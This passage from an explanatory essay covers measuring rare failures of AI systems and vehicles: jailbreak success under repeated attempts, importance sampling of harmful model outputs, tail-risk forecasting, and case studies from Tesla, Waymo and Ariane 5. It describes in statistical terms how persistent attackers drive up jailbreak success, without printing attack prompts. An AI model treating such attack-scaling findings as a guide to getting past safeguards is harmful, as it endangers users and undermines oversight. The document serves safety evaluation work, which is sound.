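| Submission for judging | 8,648 in 67,634 | 12.8% |
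| Participant | 8,648 by 464 people | 18.6 each |

Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack, so they had discarded most of the attempts that failed. The lower figure could be too low, because nobody judged the chats that participants didn't submit, and some of those may have contained successful attacks.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which over 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, a success rate of 3.4 per cent. But with a subset of the competition's attacks, ten queries were enough to make most models violate their policies on nearly 100 per cent of the behaviours tested.

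Published comparisons of attack methods often mix success per attempt with success over many attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines one that reported a success rate of 89 per cent for a new method and 31 per cent for an older one. The new method got 392 answers to each harmful request and kept the most promising, while the older one got a single answer. A request that works only 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers state what counts as success, which distribution of goals they are sampling from, and what resources the attacker has, because a success rate is hard to interpret without these, just as a failure probability is hard to interpret without a specified deployment.

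Persistence matters more against some goals than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each harmful request its own success probability and draw those probabilities from a beta distribution with parameters α and β. For large N, the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds is then about

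1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of requests that still resist therefore shrinks as N^(−α). With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the success rate grows like this:

| Attempts per request | Requests on which at least one attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 41% |
| 100 | 74% |
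| 1,000 | 89% |

If every request had the same 9 per cent chance of success per attempt, 100 attempts would succeed on practically all of them. The success rate grows more slowly than that because some requests almost never work. In tests on real models, this approach used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 percentage points for a simple baseline. The ranking of attack methods could change as attempts increased. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method started behind another but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted values of α and β may change with the chosen set of requests.

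### What a red-team sample establishes

One confirmed failure proves that the system can fail in that way, but a red team that finds nothing provides only weak evidence of safety, since it may have lacked time or skill.

Testers can also use a red-team sample to estimate how likely a certain kind of input is to cause a failure. They need a repeatable way of producing such inputs, and they must count every input, including those that didn't cause a failure. The share that did is an estimate of the failure probability for that class of demand, which is one of the terms in the weighted sum used for reweighting. The estimate applies to the class as the testers produced it, and real users may write such requests differently.

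Errors by the grader do less damage here than in a sample of ordinary use. If a grader catches a share s of real failures and raises a false alarm on a share f of harmless outputs, the rate it measures is

s × q + f × (1 − q)

Suppose the grader catches 90 per cent of failures and has a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. If the true failure rate on red-team inputs is 10 per cent, the measured rate will be 9.9 per cent. But with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 on ordinary inputs, the measured rate will be about 1 per cent, which is 100 times too high, because false alarms far outnumber real failures when failures are this rare.

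However, the inputs have to belong to the class. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published test set. They judged that only one clearly asked for an answer that would break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such prompts is therefore not evidence of danger.

### Weighting inputs by how common they are

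Importance weighting corrects a sample from one distribution so that it estimates a quantity under another. Write p(x) for the share of real use that consists of input x, r(x) for its share of the red team's draws, and f(x) for the probability that the system fails on it. The failure probability in use is the sum over all inputs:

Q = Σ p(x) f(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by r(x) leaves the sum unchanged, as long as r(x) is not zero:

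Q = Σ r(x) × [p(x)/r(x)] × f(x)

The right side is an average over the red team's inputs, in which a failure on input x counts as p(x)/r(x) failures. The tester therefore adds up these weights for the failures found and divides by the total number of tests. The weight is below 1 for inputs that the red team tries more often than users do, and above 1 for inputs that it tries less often.

The same calculation works with classes of input. In this hypothetical example, a red team runs 1,000 tests, and nobody on it has thought of the third class:

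| Class of request | Share of use | Tests | Failures | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.5% | 100 | 0 | 9.85 |
| Manipulative | 1% | 900 | 90 | 0.011 |
| Unsuspected | 0.5% | 0 | None seen | Undefined |

The raw failure rate is 9 per cent. The weighted estimate is 90 × 0.011/1,000, or about 1 in 1,000. If the unsuspected class fails half the time, it adds another 2.5 failures per 1,000 uses, so the true rate is at least 3.5 in 1,000. Running a million more tests with the same mix would narrow the uncertainty around the weighted estimate without correcting it. The derivation does not hold where r(x) is zero, because there are no test results to weight.

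Checking the average weight won't reveal the missing third class either. The weights should average 1 over all the tests, and a tester who knew the true shares would find an average of only 0.995. But a tester who has never thought of the third class will assume that ordinary requests make up 99 per cent of use, which makes the average exactly 1.

The estimate is less certain than it looks, even for the classes it covers. Only 100 of the tests used ordinary requests. None of them failed, but the bound for known classes still allows an overall failure rate of about 3 in 100. One failure among those requests would have raised the estimate from 1 to 11 in 1,000. The red team's 900 other tests provide no evidence against failures on ordinary requests.

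Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that the sampling distribution must cover every region where failures occur, and that building such a distribution generally requires the information the method is meant to provide. Red-teamers also don't draw prompts from a known distribution, so the probability r(x) that they would write a particular prompt x is unknown. In practice, a developer can weight human attacks only by broad class.

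### Weighting the model's answers

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. A tester with access to the model can therefore calculate the exact probability of any answer, so importance weighting suits answers much better than human prompts.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) keep the query fixed and sample answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

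Their work began with a test of 313 harmful queries, with no attempt to disguise them, on five fairly small models. A greedy answer is the one a model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. The table compares one greedy answer with 10,000 random ones:

| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
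| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of queries on which the model failed at least once in 10,000 tries. It does not mean that most of the model's answers were harmful, because for many of those queries the failure probability was tiny. A test with one answer per query would probably have found no failure on them.

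Rewording a query can change its risk by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each query, without trying to make them more effective. For one query, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28 per cent with the riskiest paraphrase. If users chose among the 26 wordings at random and only that paraphrase ever failed, the query's failure rate would be about 1 per cent, roughly 80,000 times the figure for the original wording. A red team that tests each topic with one prompt may therefore miss almost all of that topic's risk.

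The smallest of these estimates are hard to check. Angell and colleagues compared theirs with brute-force results from 10,000 samples, which would contain one failure on average if the true probability were 1 in 10,000, and almost certainly none if it were 1 in 8 million. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) chose events whose probabilities they could estimate reliably by other means, down to 1 in a billion. On two small models, their version of importance sampling was over 800 times as efficient as brute force for the rarest events in their most easily checked tests. Even so, the range containing 95 per cent of the estimates extended to errors of about a factor of 16.

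The sample can miss answers in the same way it can miss inputs. Yang and colleagues describe under-coverage, in which the altered model repeatedly produces one easily found kind of failure and rarely produces others that matter under the real model. The estimate is then usually too low, but occasionally it is far too high because an answer the altered model rarely produces appears in the sample and gets a very large weight.

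*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) tests two ways of using an altered model to estimate how often the real one writes insecure code. Reweighting the altered model's samples was the more accurate method when a failure could take only one form, such as an unsafe comparison of two secret values. On longer pieces of code, failures took several forms that the altered model didn't always reproduce, and reweighting was sometimes far off. Measuring the failure rate in the altered model and extrapolating back towards the real one worked better in those cases. Overall, 37 of 41 estimates fell within a factor of three of direct measurements.

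All three methods estimate f(x), the chance of failure on given inputs. A developer still has to find p(x), the share of use those inputs make up.

### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures on a large number of queries from a much smaller test in which nothing went wrong. They first estimate a failure probability for each test query, for example by sampling many answers to it. A query that produced no harmful answer in one try may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing one, and this chance is higher for some queries than for others.

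They then turn each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the small probabilities. It is −2.6 for a probability of 1 in a million, −1.5 for 1 in 100 and 0.4 for 1 in 2. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is close to a straight line at the top end:

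ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they find the score that only 1 in n queries should exceed, by setting S = 1/n:

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

Converting this score back gives a failure probability. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the line passes through a probability of 1 in 100,000 for the top 1 per cent of queries and 1 in 1,000 for the top 0.1 per cent. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by 0.6, which leads to the following forecasts:

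| Number of queries | Forecast failure probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 8.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 22% |

Adding up the failure probabilities along the line gives about 9 expected failures in a million queries, with one answer to each. The test of 1,000 queries, also with one answer to each, would have had a 99 per cent chance of showing no failures. By the rule of three, that result would only support an upper bound of 3,000 failures in a million. The forecast is far more informative, but it depends on the line staying straight for another three orders of magnitude.

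Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote up to 100,000 requests about each, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual figure 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The forecast was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

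The average error was a factor of about 50, even though most forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have missed by factors of thousands on average. Many of those misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points. Most of these tests used the probability of one harmful sentence as a stand-in for all harmful answers. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was a factor of 1.5.

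These results all depend on the test and deployment queries coming from the same distribution. The experiments met this condition because the researchers randomly split one pool of generated queries, so the forecast is about further requests from the same generator. Jones and colleagues say that they did not study differences between test and deployment queries, and that real adversaries may adapt to the model. Angell and colleagues also successfully predicted the worst risk on unseen queries, but they too had randomly split a single set of paraphrases.

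### A rare class missing from the test

Schwarzer and Niekum analyse how such forecasts go wrong. They first find that the method tends to overestimate the risk even when the top end of the distribution is perfectly straight. One reason is that the highest score in a sample usually stands further above the second-highest than their ranks imply, which makes the fitted line climb too fast. If the table above gave the true values, forecasts for 100,000 queries from tests of 1,000 would typically be about 21 per cent instead of 8.3 per cent. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only a third of their forecasts were too low.

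The distribution may also curve. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to several measures of real conversations from WildChat, such as the length and toxicity of the text. Most forecasts were too high on average but one kind was too low, so a developer can't assume the error will be in the safe direction.

The most dangerous error occurs when a rare class of queries with a high failure rate is missing from the test. If the class makes up a share ε of all queries, the chance that a test of m queries contains none of them while a deployment of N queries contains at least one is

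(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

Suppose the class makes up 1 in 5,000 queries. The probability that a test of 1,000 queries contains none of them is 0.9998^1,000, or about 82 per cent. A deployment of a million queries will contain about 200 and is almost certain to contain at least one, so the second factor is practically 1.

If queries in this class fail half the time, they cause about 100 failures per million. The forecast in the example was 9, so the true total would be about 12 times as high. The ten scores behind the forecast all came from other queries, so they would have been the same whether the missing class never failed or always did.

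The other 18 per cent of tests include one or more of these queries. They rank highest and change the slope of the line, so two developers who run the same kind of test on the same model could publish very different forecasts. The rule of three is much less sensitive to this. Its bound of 3,000 failures per million is well above the actual rate of 109 per million, because it allows for a class of queries like this one.

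Statistical refinements don't help when the test contains no queries from the class. Schwarzer and Niekum explain that a developer can recalibrate forecasts against past errors, fit a different curve or use more than ten scores, but none of these can recover information the test never collected. A random test would need about 15,000 queries for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from the class.

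Their own proposal is to train the model so its failures become easier to forecast. In an experiment where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On a larger model, tested in just three runs, the factor was only about 1.4. The training also needs examples of the rare class, so it can't help with a class nobody has thought of. Without a safeguard in the method, the training often made models more predictable by making them fail more.

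### Measuring the class and its share separately

Once a developer suspects that a class exists, it is much cheaper to test it directly than to wait for it to appear in a random sample. With this class separated from the rest, the weighted sum used for reweighting has two terms:

Q = p_C × q_C + (1 − p_C) × q_rest

Here p_C is the share of demands in the class, q_C is the failure probability within it, and q_rest is the failure probability for all other demands. Targeted red-teaming estimates q_C, and representative tests estimate q_rest. The share p_C has to come from another source, usually a log of real use.

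Suppose testers run 300 independent queries from the class and 150 fail. Reviewers then search 100,000 logged queries and find 20 that belong to it. The results combine as follows:

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability in the class | 50% | 44% to 56% |
| Share of use | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 8,200 to 1 in 3,200 |
| Failures per million, if the class fails 50% of the time | 100 | 61 to 154 |

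Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the share. Doubling the number of red-team tests would barely narrow the final range, but searching four times as many logs would roughly halve its width.

If all 300 targeted tests had passed, the class's failure probability would be at most 1 per cent, and the class would contribute no more than about 3 failures per million queries, even if its share of queries were at the top of the range. A random sample would need about 1.5 million queries to include 300 from the class. The developer still needs representative tests of all other queries, because the red team's finding no failures isn't evidence about them.

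Finding members of a rare class in a log is difficult. Suppose 20 of 100,000 queries belong to the class, and an automated filter flags all 20 but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 120 queries, so without human review the developer would overestimate the class's share by a factor of six. A filter that misses half of the class would instead lead to an underestimate, and the missed queries might be the ones with unusual wording, which the red team is also less likely to have tried.

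The red team's queries also have to resemble real ones. Because paraphrases can differ so much in risk, testers should take their wording from logged queries where they can, or at least test many phrasings. If they deliberately make the queries harder than real ones, the estimate of q_C will tend to be too high, which is acceptable for an upper bound but misleading in a comparison between two models.

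### When attackers choose the share

Some classes of requests make up a reasonably stable share of traffic. People who ask about a rare illness or write in an uncommon language mostly do so whether or not the model handles those requests well, so a developer can estimate the share from last month's log, with a margin for growth.

Attackers choose their requests based on how the model responds. If a kind of request works, people repeat it and share it, so its share of queries grows because its failure rate is high. In the example, if a working prompt circulated and raised the class from 1 in 5,000 queries to 1 in 100, failures would rise from 100 to 5,000 per million with no change in the model. The interval in the table is far below 5,000 because it covers only sampling error in a log from before the prompt spread. A fix can also shift attackers to another class whose share in the log was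 close to zero.

A developer can give a range of shares for such a class, but the upper end will be a guess about other people's behaviour. Where the harm is serious, it is safer to leave out the share and make a claim about an attacker, treating one attacker's whole campaign against one goal as a single demand. With the illustrative figures from Feng and colleagues' model, an attacker who can make ten attempts succeeds on 41 per cent of goals, and one who can make 1,000 succeeds on 89 per cent. The claim then accounts for the attacker's persistence and shows what the developer could gain by limiting attempts.

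The number of attackers still matters. Even if each campaign has only a 1 per cent chance of success, 300 independent campaigns have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attackers share what they learn, so their campaigns are not independent. Once one succeeds, the others may need only a single attempt each.

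## Cases where combined records hid or exaggerated risk

A combined record can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is in the setting that matters. The best-documented examples of both errors come from cars and rockets, because companies track car crashes per mile driven and investigators examine each rocket failure individually. AI companies have described similar problems, usually with fewer figures.

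### Tesla Autopilot and the roads it drove on

In 2018 Tesla began publishing the average distance its cars travelled between crashes, with and without Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. Over the eleven quarters to March 2021, cars on Autopilot had 43 per cent fewer crashes per mile than Teslas that people drove themselves with safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Both crash rates combined all types of road.

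Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, separated freeways from other roads. In a study of 28 cars, mostly Teslas, 93 per cent of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles an hour, compared with 30 per cent of manually driven miles. A larger study, which recorded about 3,500 American drivers, found that crashes per mile were 2.01 times as common off freeways as on them. If the freeway crash rate is set at 1, the two mixes of road have these average rates:

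Autopilot's roads: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07

Manual drivers' roads: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

The first figure is 37 per cent lower than the second. A system that had no effect on safety would therefore have looked 37 per cent safer than manual driving. After reweighting both records to the national mix of roads, Goodall found that Autopilot's average advantage shrank from 43 to 10 per cent. In 2 of the 11 quarters, Autopilot had the higher crash rate.

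Goodall also adjusted for age, which raised the estimated crash rates by about 11 per cent. Only 13 per cent of Tesla owners in a survey were under 40, compared with 38 per cent of licensed US drivers, and the youngest drivers crash most. The adjustment applies to Tesla drivers whether or not they use Autopilot, so it matters mainly for comparisons with the general public.

The 10 per cent is itself uncertain, because it depends on how much more often Teslas crash off freeways. Goodall took the ratio of 2.01 from crashes that were severe or serious enough to report to the police. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed. For airbag crashes alone, the study of American drivers gives a ratio of about 0.9, but from only nine or so crashes. A later set of Tesla figures, Tesla's *Article 39*, implies a ratio of about 3.5 for manually driven Teslas in 2025. Repeating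 the calculation with each ratio gives very different answers:

| Crash rate off freeways, relative to freeways | Autopilot's crash rate compared with manual driving |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% lower |
| 2.01 (Goodall's choice) | 10% lower |
| 2.33 | The same |
| 3.5 | 33% higher |

The last row draws on over 12,000 collisions, but they involved newer cars, and Tesla defines "highway" differently from Goodall. None of these rows is a good estimate of Autopilot's effect. The combined record was compatible with Autopilot preventing crashes, causing them or making no difference.

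Grouping crashes and miles by type of road could have revealed this from the start. The difference in roads was predictable because Tesla recommended Autopilot only for freeways during most of this period, and Tesla has since shown that it can group the data this way.

### Tesla's later figures

Tesla argues that comparing its cars with each other is the most direct and valid method, because they come from one fleet and report crashes in the same way. This comparison removes many differences between cars, but not the differences between trips on which people use the system and trips on which they don't.

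*Article 39*, which Tesla prepared to win approval from European regulators, goes further. It covers FSD (Supervised), a later system that also drives on city streets, still with a human watching. These are the North American figures for major collisions, meaning those that set off an airbag or similar restraint, from January to October 2025. The manually driven cars had active safety features:

| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD collisions per million miles | Manual collisions per million miles |
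|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 |

The bottom row makes FSD look 61 per cent safer than manual driving. At the manual rates, cars covering FSD's mix of roads would have had about 750 major collisions. The FSD cars had 382, which is 49 per cent fewer. The correction is much smaller than it was for Autopilot because people now use FSD on a more ordinary mix of roads.

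Tesla acknowledges that the figures don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, argues that drivers probably use FSD on easier miles, partly because it reportedly switches off in conditions such as sun glare. Manual miles would have to be about twice as dangerous as FSD miles on the same type of road to explain all of FSD's remaining advantage. That is a large difference, but these data can't rule it out.

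The record also covers the car and a supervising driver together, so it provides little evidence about how often the software would crash unsupervised. A safety case for driverless Teslas couldn't use these rates unchanged.

### A comparison group that got worse

Regrouping can also exaggerate the risk of whatever the system is compared with. Tesla's early reports had separate crash rates for manual driving with and without active safety features. In January 2023 it merged these into a single category, "not using Autopilot technology", and revised its past figures. Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, compared the two versions. For the first quarter of 2021, they give these crashes per 100 million miles:

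| | Original report | Revised report |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 23.9 | 21.6 |
| Manual, with active safety features | 48.8 | Merged |
| Manual, without them | 102.2 | Merged |
| All manual driving | Not given | 101.6 |

Readers could have calculated from the original report that Teslas on Autopilot crashed 51 per cent less often than manually driven Teslas with their safety features on. The revised report allowed only one comparison, which made Autopilot look 79 per cent safer.

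The merged rate of 101.6 is hard to explain. A merged rate has to lie between the rates of its parts, and to reach this one, about 99 per cent of manual miles would need to have been without active safety features. But the cars turn on emergency braking by default at the start of every drive, and in a survey of several makes, 93 per cent of similar systems were on. In Tesla's figures for 2025, cars without the features account for less than 1 per cent of manual miles.

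Goodall found that the merged rate was higher than both original rates in 8 of the 11 quarters with both kinds of report. Tesla said it had removed duplicate crashes, duplicate mileage records and events in which no restraint deployed, which could explain some of this. Goodall suggests that the revision may also have left out some crashes and miles with active safety features, or that Tesla sorts crashes by an unpublished rule. Which explanation is right can't be determined from public data. A published list of the crashes and miles in each category would have let readers check the merger.

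### Waymo's streets and freeways

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 Waymo estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95 per cent less common.

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes repeated incidents of this kind and a video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an imminent hazard to public safety.

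The good overall rate and the bad local one can both be true. Waymo's human benchmark covers the kinds of streets its taxis mainly use and leaves out freeways, so the 82 per cent reduction is not an estimate for freeway driving. A small part of the record can also be much worse than the whole. Suppose that in some setting that makes up 1 per cent of the miles, Waymo's cars had twice the average human rate of injury crashes. That setting would contribute about 20 of the roughly 180 injury crashes in the record, and the overall reduction would still be 82 per cent. If that setting grew to 10 per cent of the miles and the rate in each setting stayed the same, the overall reduction would still be 66 per cent.

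Waymo's published breakdowns show that the advantage varies even on ordinary streets:

| Part of the record | Fewer injury crashes than human drivers |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | 90% |
| Phoenix | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 65% |
| Collisions between vehicles at intersections | 96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 48% |

Waymo's advantage over human drivers differs between San Francisco and Los Angeles mostly because the human crash rates differ. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, while Waymo has 0.67 and 0.86. A forecast for a new city therefore needs that city's human rate as well as Waymo's record elsewhere.

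Separating out freeway miles alone would not have revealed the construction problem, because a car that drives into a closed lane adds to the count of injury crashes only if someone gets hurt. To measure this failure, an assessor would treat each encounter with a closure as a demand and each wrongful entry as a failure. Three wrongful entries would be alarming in 30 encounters but might be tolerable in 30,000, depending on how dangerous each one was.

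The three entries on November 5 were also not independent failures, because the cars run the same driving software and met the same closure. If one misread the signs or cones, the others probably would too. A fleet that adds many miles of experience in a week can also repeat one mistake many times before anyone corrects it.

Warning signs had appeared before November, and this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had stopped its freeway rides over safety problems. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas and suspended it in all five, although California's order applied only within the state. Waymo sensibly treated freeways outside California as belonging to the same class for this failure, because construction closures in Phoenix or Miami could expose the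 same software weakness.

### A new trajectory for old software

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes a launch failure after engineers reused a component outside the conditions in which it had worked. On its first flight, on June 4, 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence.

Ariane 5's inertial reference system, which tracked the rocket's position and motion, ran software from the earlier Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster early in its flight. A number related to that speed became too large for the format the software converted it to, and the resulting error shut the unit down. A backup unit ran the same software under the same conditions and failed at almost the same time.

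Duplicate hardware protects against faults that occur independently. If each unit had failed at random on 1 flight in 1,000, both would have failed together on only 1 flight in a million. But a fault in their shared software caused both failures, so multiplying the probabilities would have been meaningless.

Each successful Ariane 4 flight was good evidence about the next Ariane 4 flight. None of those flights tested the software at the horizontal speeds that Ariane 5 would reach, so another hundred would not have exposed the fault. Engineers needed to group the records by the range of inputs the component had received rather than by its name.

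They could have done this before the launch, because they knew the planned trajectory. The board, as quoted by This Day in Aviation, said that the extensive reviews and tests of Ariane 5 did not include adequate analysis and testing of the inertial reference system. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* calls for complete tests with as much real equipment as possible and realistic input data. The board also recommended switching off the alignment function right after lift-off. That function contained the faulty conversion, and Ariane 5 did not need it in flight.

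### Safeguards that weakened in long conversations

OpenAI's admission in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations concerned a change in the setting, not in the model. OpenAI didn't give separate failure rates for short and long conversations, so the size of the problem is unknown. A hypothetical example shows how a combined rate could have hidden it:

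| Conversations | Share of use | Failure rate | Failures in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 98% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Long | 2% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| All | 100% | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |

Two-thirds of the failures would come from the 2 per cent of conversations that were long, so long conversations would fail over 30 times as often as the average suggests. Once the developer had found the 30 failures, they could sort them by conversation length in minutes, because the length is recorded in every log. The difference between long and short conversations would then be easy to see.

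Finding the failures is harder. A grader that reads only the last few messages might miss a plan for suicide that the user mentioned an hour earlier.

Sorting conversations by length would not explain the failures. People in distress may talk to a chatbot for longer, so the model could fail more often in long conversations because they are about harder subjects. A developer could separate the effect of length from that of subject by giving the model the same dangerous request at the beginning of some conversations and after many harmless messages in others. If the model fails more often in the second set, length itself weakens the safeguards.

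The Decoder reports that OpenAI later put the reliability of an updated GPT-5 at over 95 per cent in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI can use this separate measure for long conversations to compare versions, although ordinary long conversations may fail less often than these challenging ones.

### Faulty servers behind an unchanged model name

In September 2025, Anthropic described serving faults that had affected only some requests, even though users were asking for the same models as before. According to Anthropic's status page, quoted in Willison (2025), one bug degraded a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, with a greater effect in the last week of that period. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) later added that the second bug had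 also affected Claude Opus 3.

The share of affected requests changed over time. According to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*, a routing error affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic did not say how much these faults raised the rate of any particular failure. Suppose a model makes a certain serious mistake in 1 of every 1,000 answers when the servers work properly and in 1 of every 10 when they don't:

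| Share of requests affected | Serious mistakes per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 16% | 17 |
| All | 100 |

A test on healthy servers before release would predict the rate in the first row. A log for all of August might show a rate near the second, while users in the worst hour faced the third on average. Anyone whose requests all went to faulty servers would have faced the rate in the last row.

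The problem shows up only if the log records which kind of server handled each request and which software it was running. The developer can then send the same test questions to every kind of server each day. An outside auditor who sees only the model's name can't do this, and may attribute the bad answers to chance or unusual prompts.

The same log would exaggerate the risk after the repairs if the developer kept the August sessions, because mistakes from the faulty servers would count against a service that no longer had the fault. The developer could justify removing those mistakes if it could identify the affected requests. Dropping every bad answer from August would also remove failures unrelated to the servers.

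### When a new version inherits old failures

Tesla's figures for FSD show how far off a forecast based on an older version's failures can be. Off highways, FSD had 77 major collisions in about 134 million miles between January and October 2024. At that rate, it would have had about 406 in the 706 million miles it drove off highways in the same months of 2025, but it had 240. Tesla says that software updates improved the system and that people began using it more on city streets after a major release, version 13, at the end of 2024.

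Tesla reported the two years separately, so the error described here is hypothetical. An assessor who used the 2024 rate at the start of 2025 to predict that year's collisions off highways would have overestimated them by about 70 per cent. By October, combining the two years would have overstated the 2025 rate by only 11 per cent, because the newer software had driven far more miles. Outdated records distort estimates most just after an update, when the developer has little data on the new software.

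Discarding the old record altogether would also have been risky. On highways, the measured rate rose by 17 per cent from 2024 to 2025, though chance could easily explain the increase. On local roads, the rate fell by 43 per cent, but 15 of the 49 collisions in 2025 occurred in October, compared with about eight expected from that month's mileage. The October rate was slightly above the 2024 average. With so few collisions, the high October rate may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that the improvement was permanent.

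### Early self-driving cars and unreported human crashes

The first comparisons of self-driving cars with human drivers made the cars look dangerous. *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles* (Schoettle and Sivak, 2015) examined cars from Google, Delphi and Audi, which had been in 11 crashes in about 1.2 million miles, or 9.2 per million. *Are Self-Driving Cars More or Less Crash-Prone?* (Crowe, 2015) reported that this was nearly five times the human rate.

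The two rates counted different events. According to the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, California required reports of every crash involving a self-driving car, however minor. Estimates of the share of all crashes that go unreported ranged from 15 to 60 per cent. Adjusting for unreported crashes would reduce a fivefold difference to somewhere between twofold and fourfold.

Schoettle and Sivak adjusted the human rate for unreported crashes. They still estimated that self-driving cars crashed more often, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so they could not rule out the opposite. The interval for self-driving cars, based on only 11 crashes, ran from about 4.6 to 16.4 crashes per million miles. They also found that the self-driving cars were not at fault in any of the crashes and that the injuries were milder overall. News reports of the alarming figure left out most of these qualifications.

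The study of American drivers that Goodall later used shows how much the definition of a crash matters. Cameras and sensors in the cars recorded crashes whether or not anyone reported them:

| Human crashes counted | Rate per million miles | Self-driving rate of 9.2, relative to this |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by "nearly five times" | About 1.9 | 4.8 times |
| Severe or serious enough to report | 6.7 | 1.4 times |
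| All recorded crashes | 26 | 0.35 times |

The last comparison probably makes the self-driving cars look safer than they are, since the cameras may have caught contacts too slight for anyone to report even in California. The middle one makes them look more dangerous than they are, because it leaves out minor human crashes but includes minor self-driving ones. A fair comparison has to use human and self-driving crashes of the same severity.

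Blanco and colleagues (2016) used Google's internal records and the camera study to compare crashes of similar severity. Goodall reports that they found a lower crash rate for Google's cars than the national estimates, although some differences in setting remained. In another analysis, Goodall found that other vehicles hit self-driving cars from behind five times as often as they hit human-driven ones, but much of the gap came from the self-driving cars spending more time in cities.

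### Errors of grouping and errors of measurement

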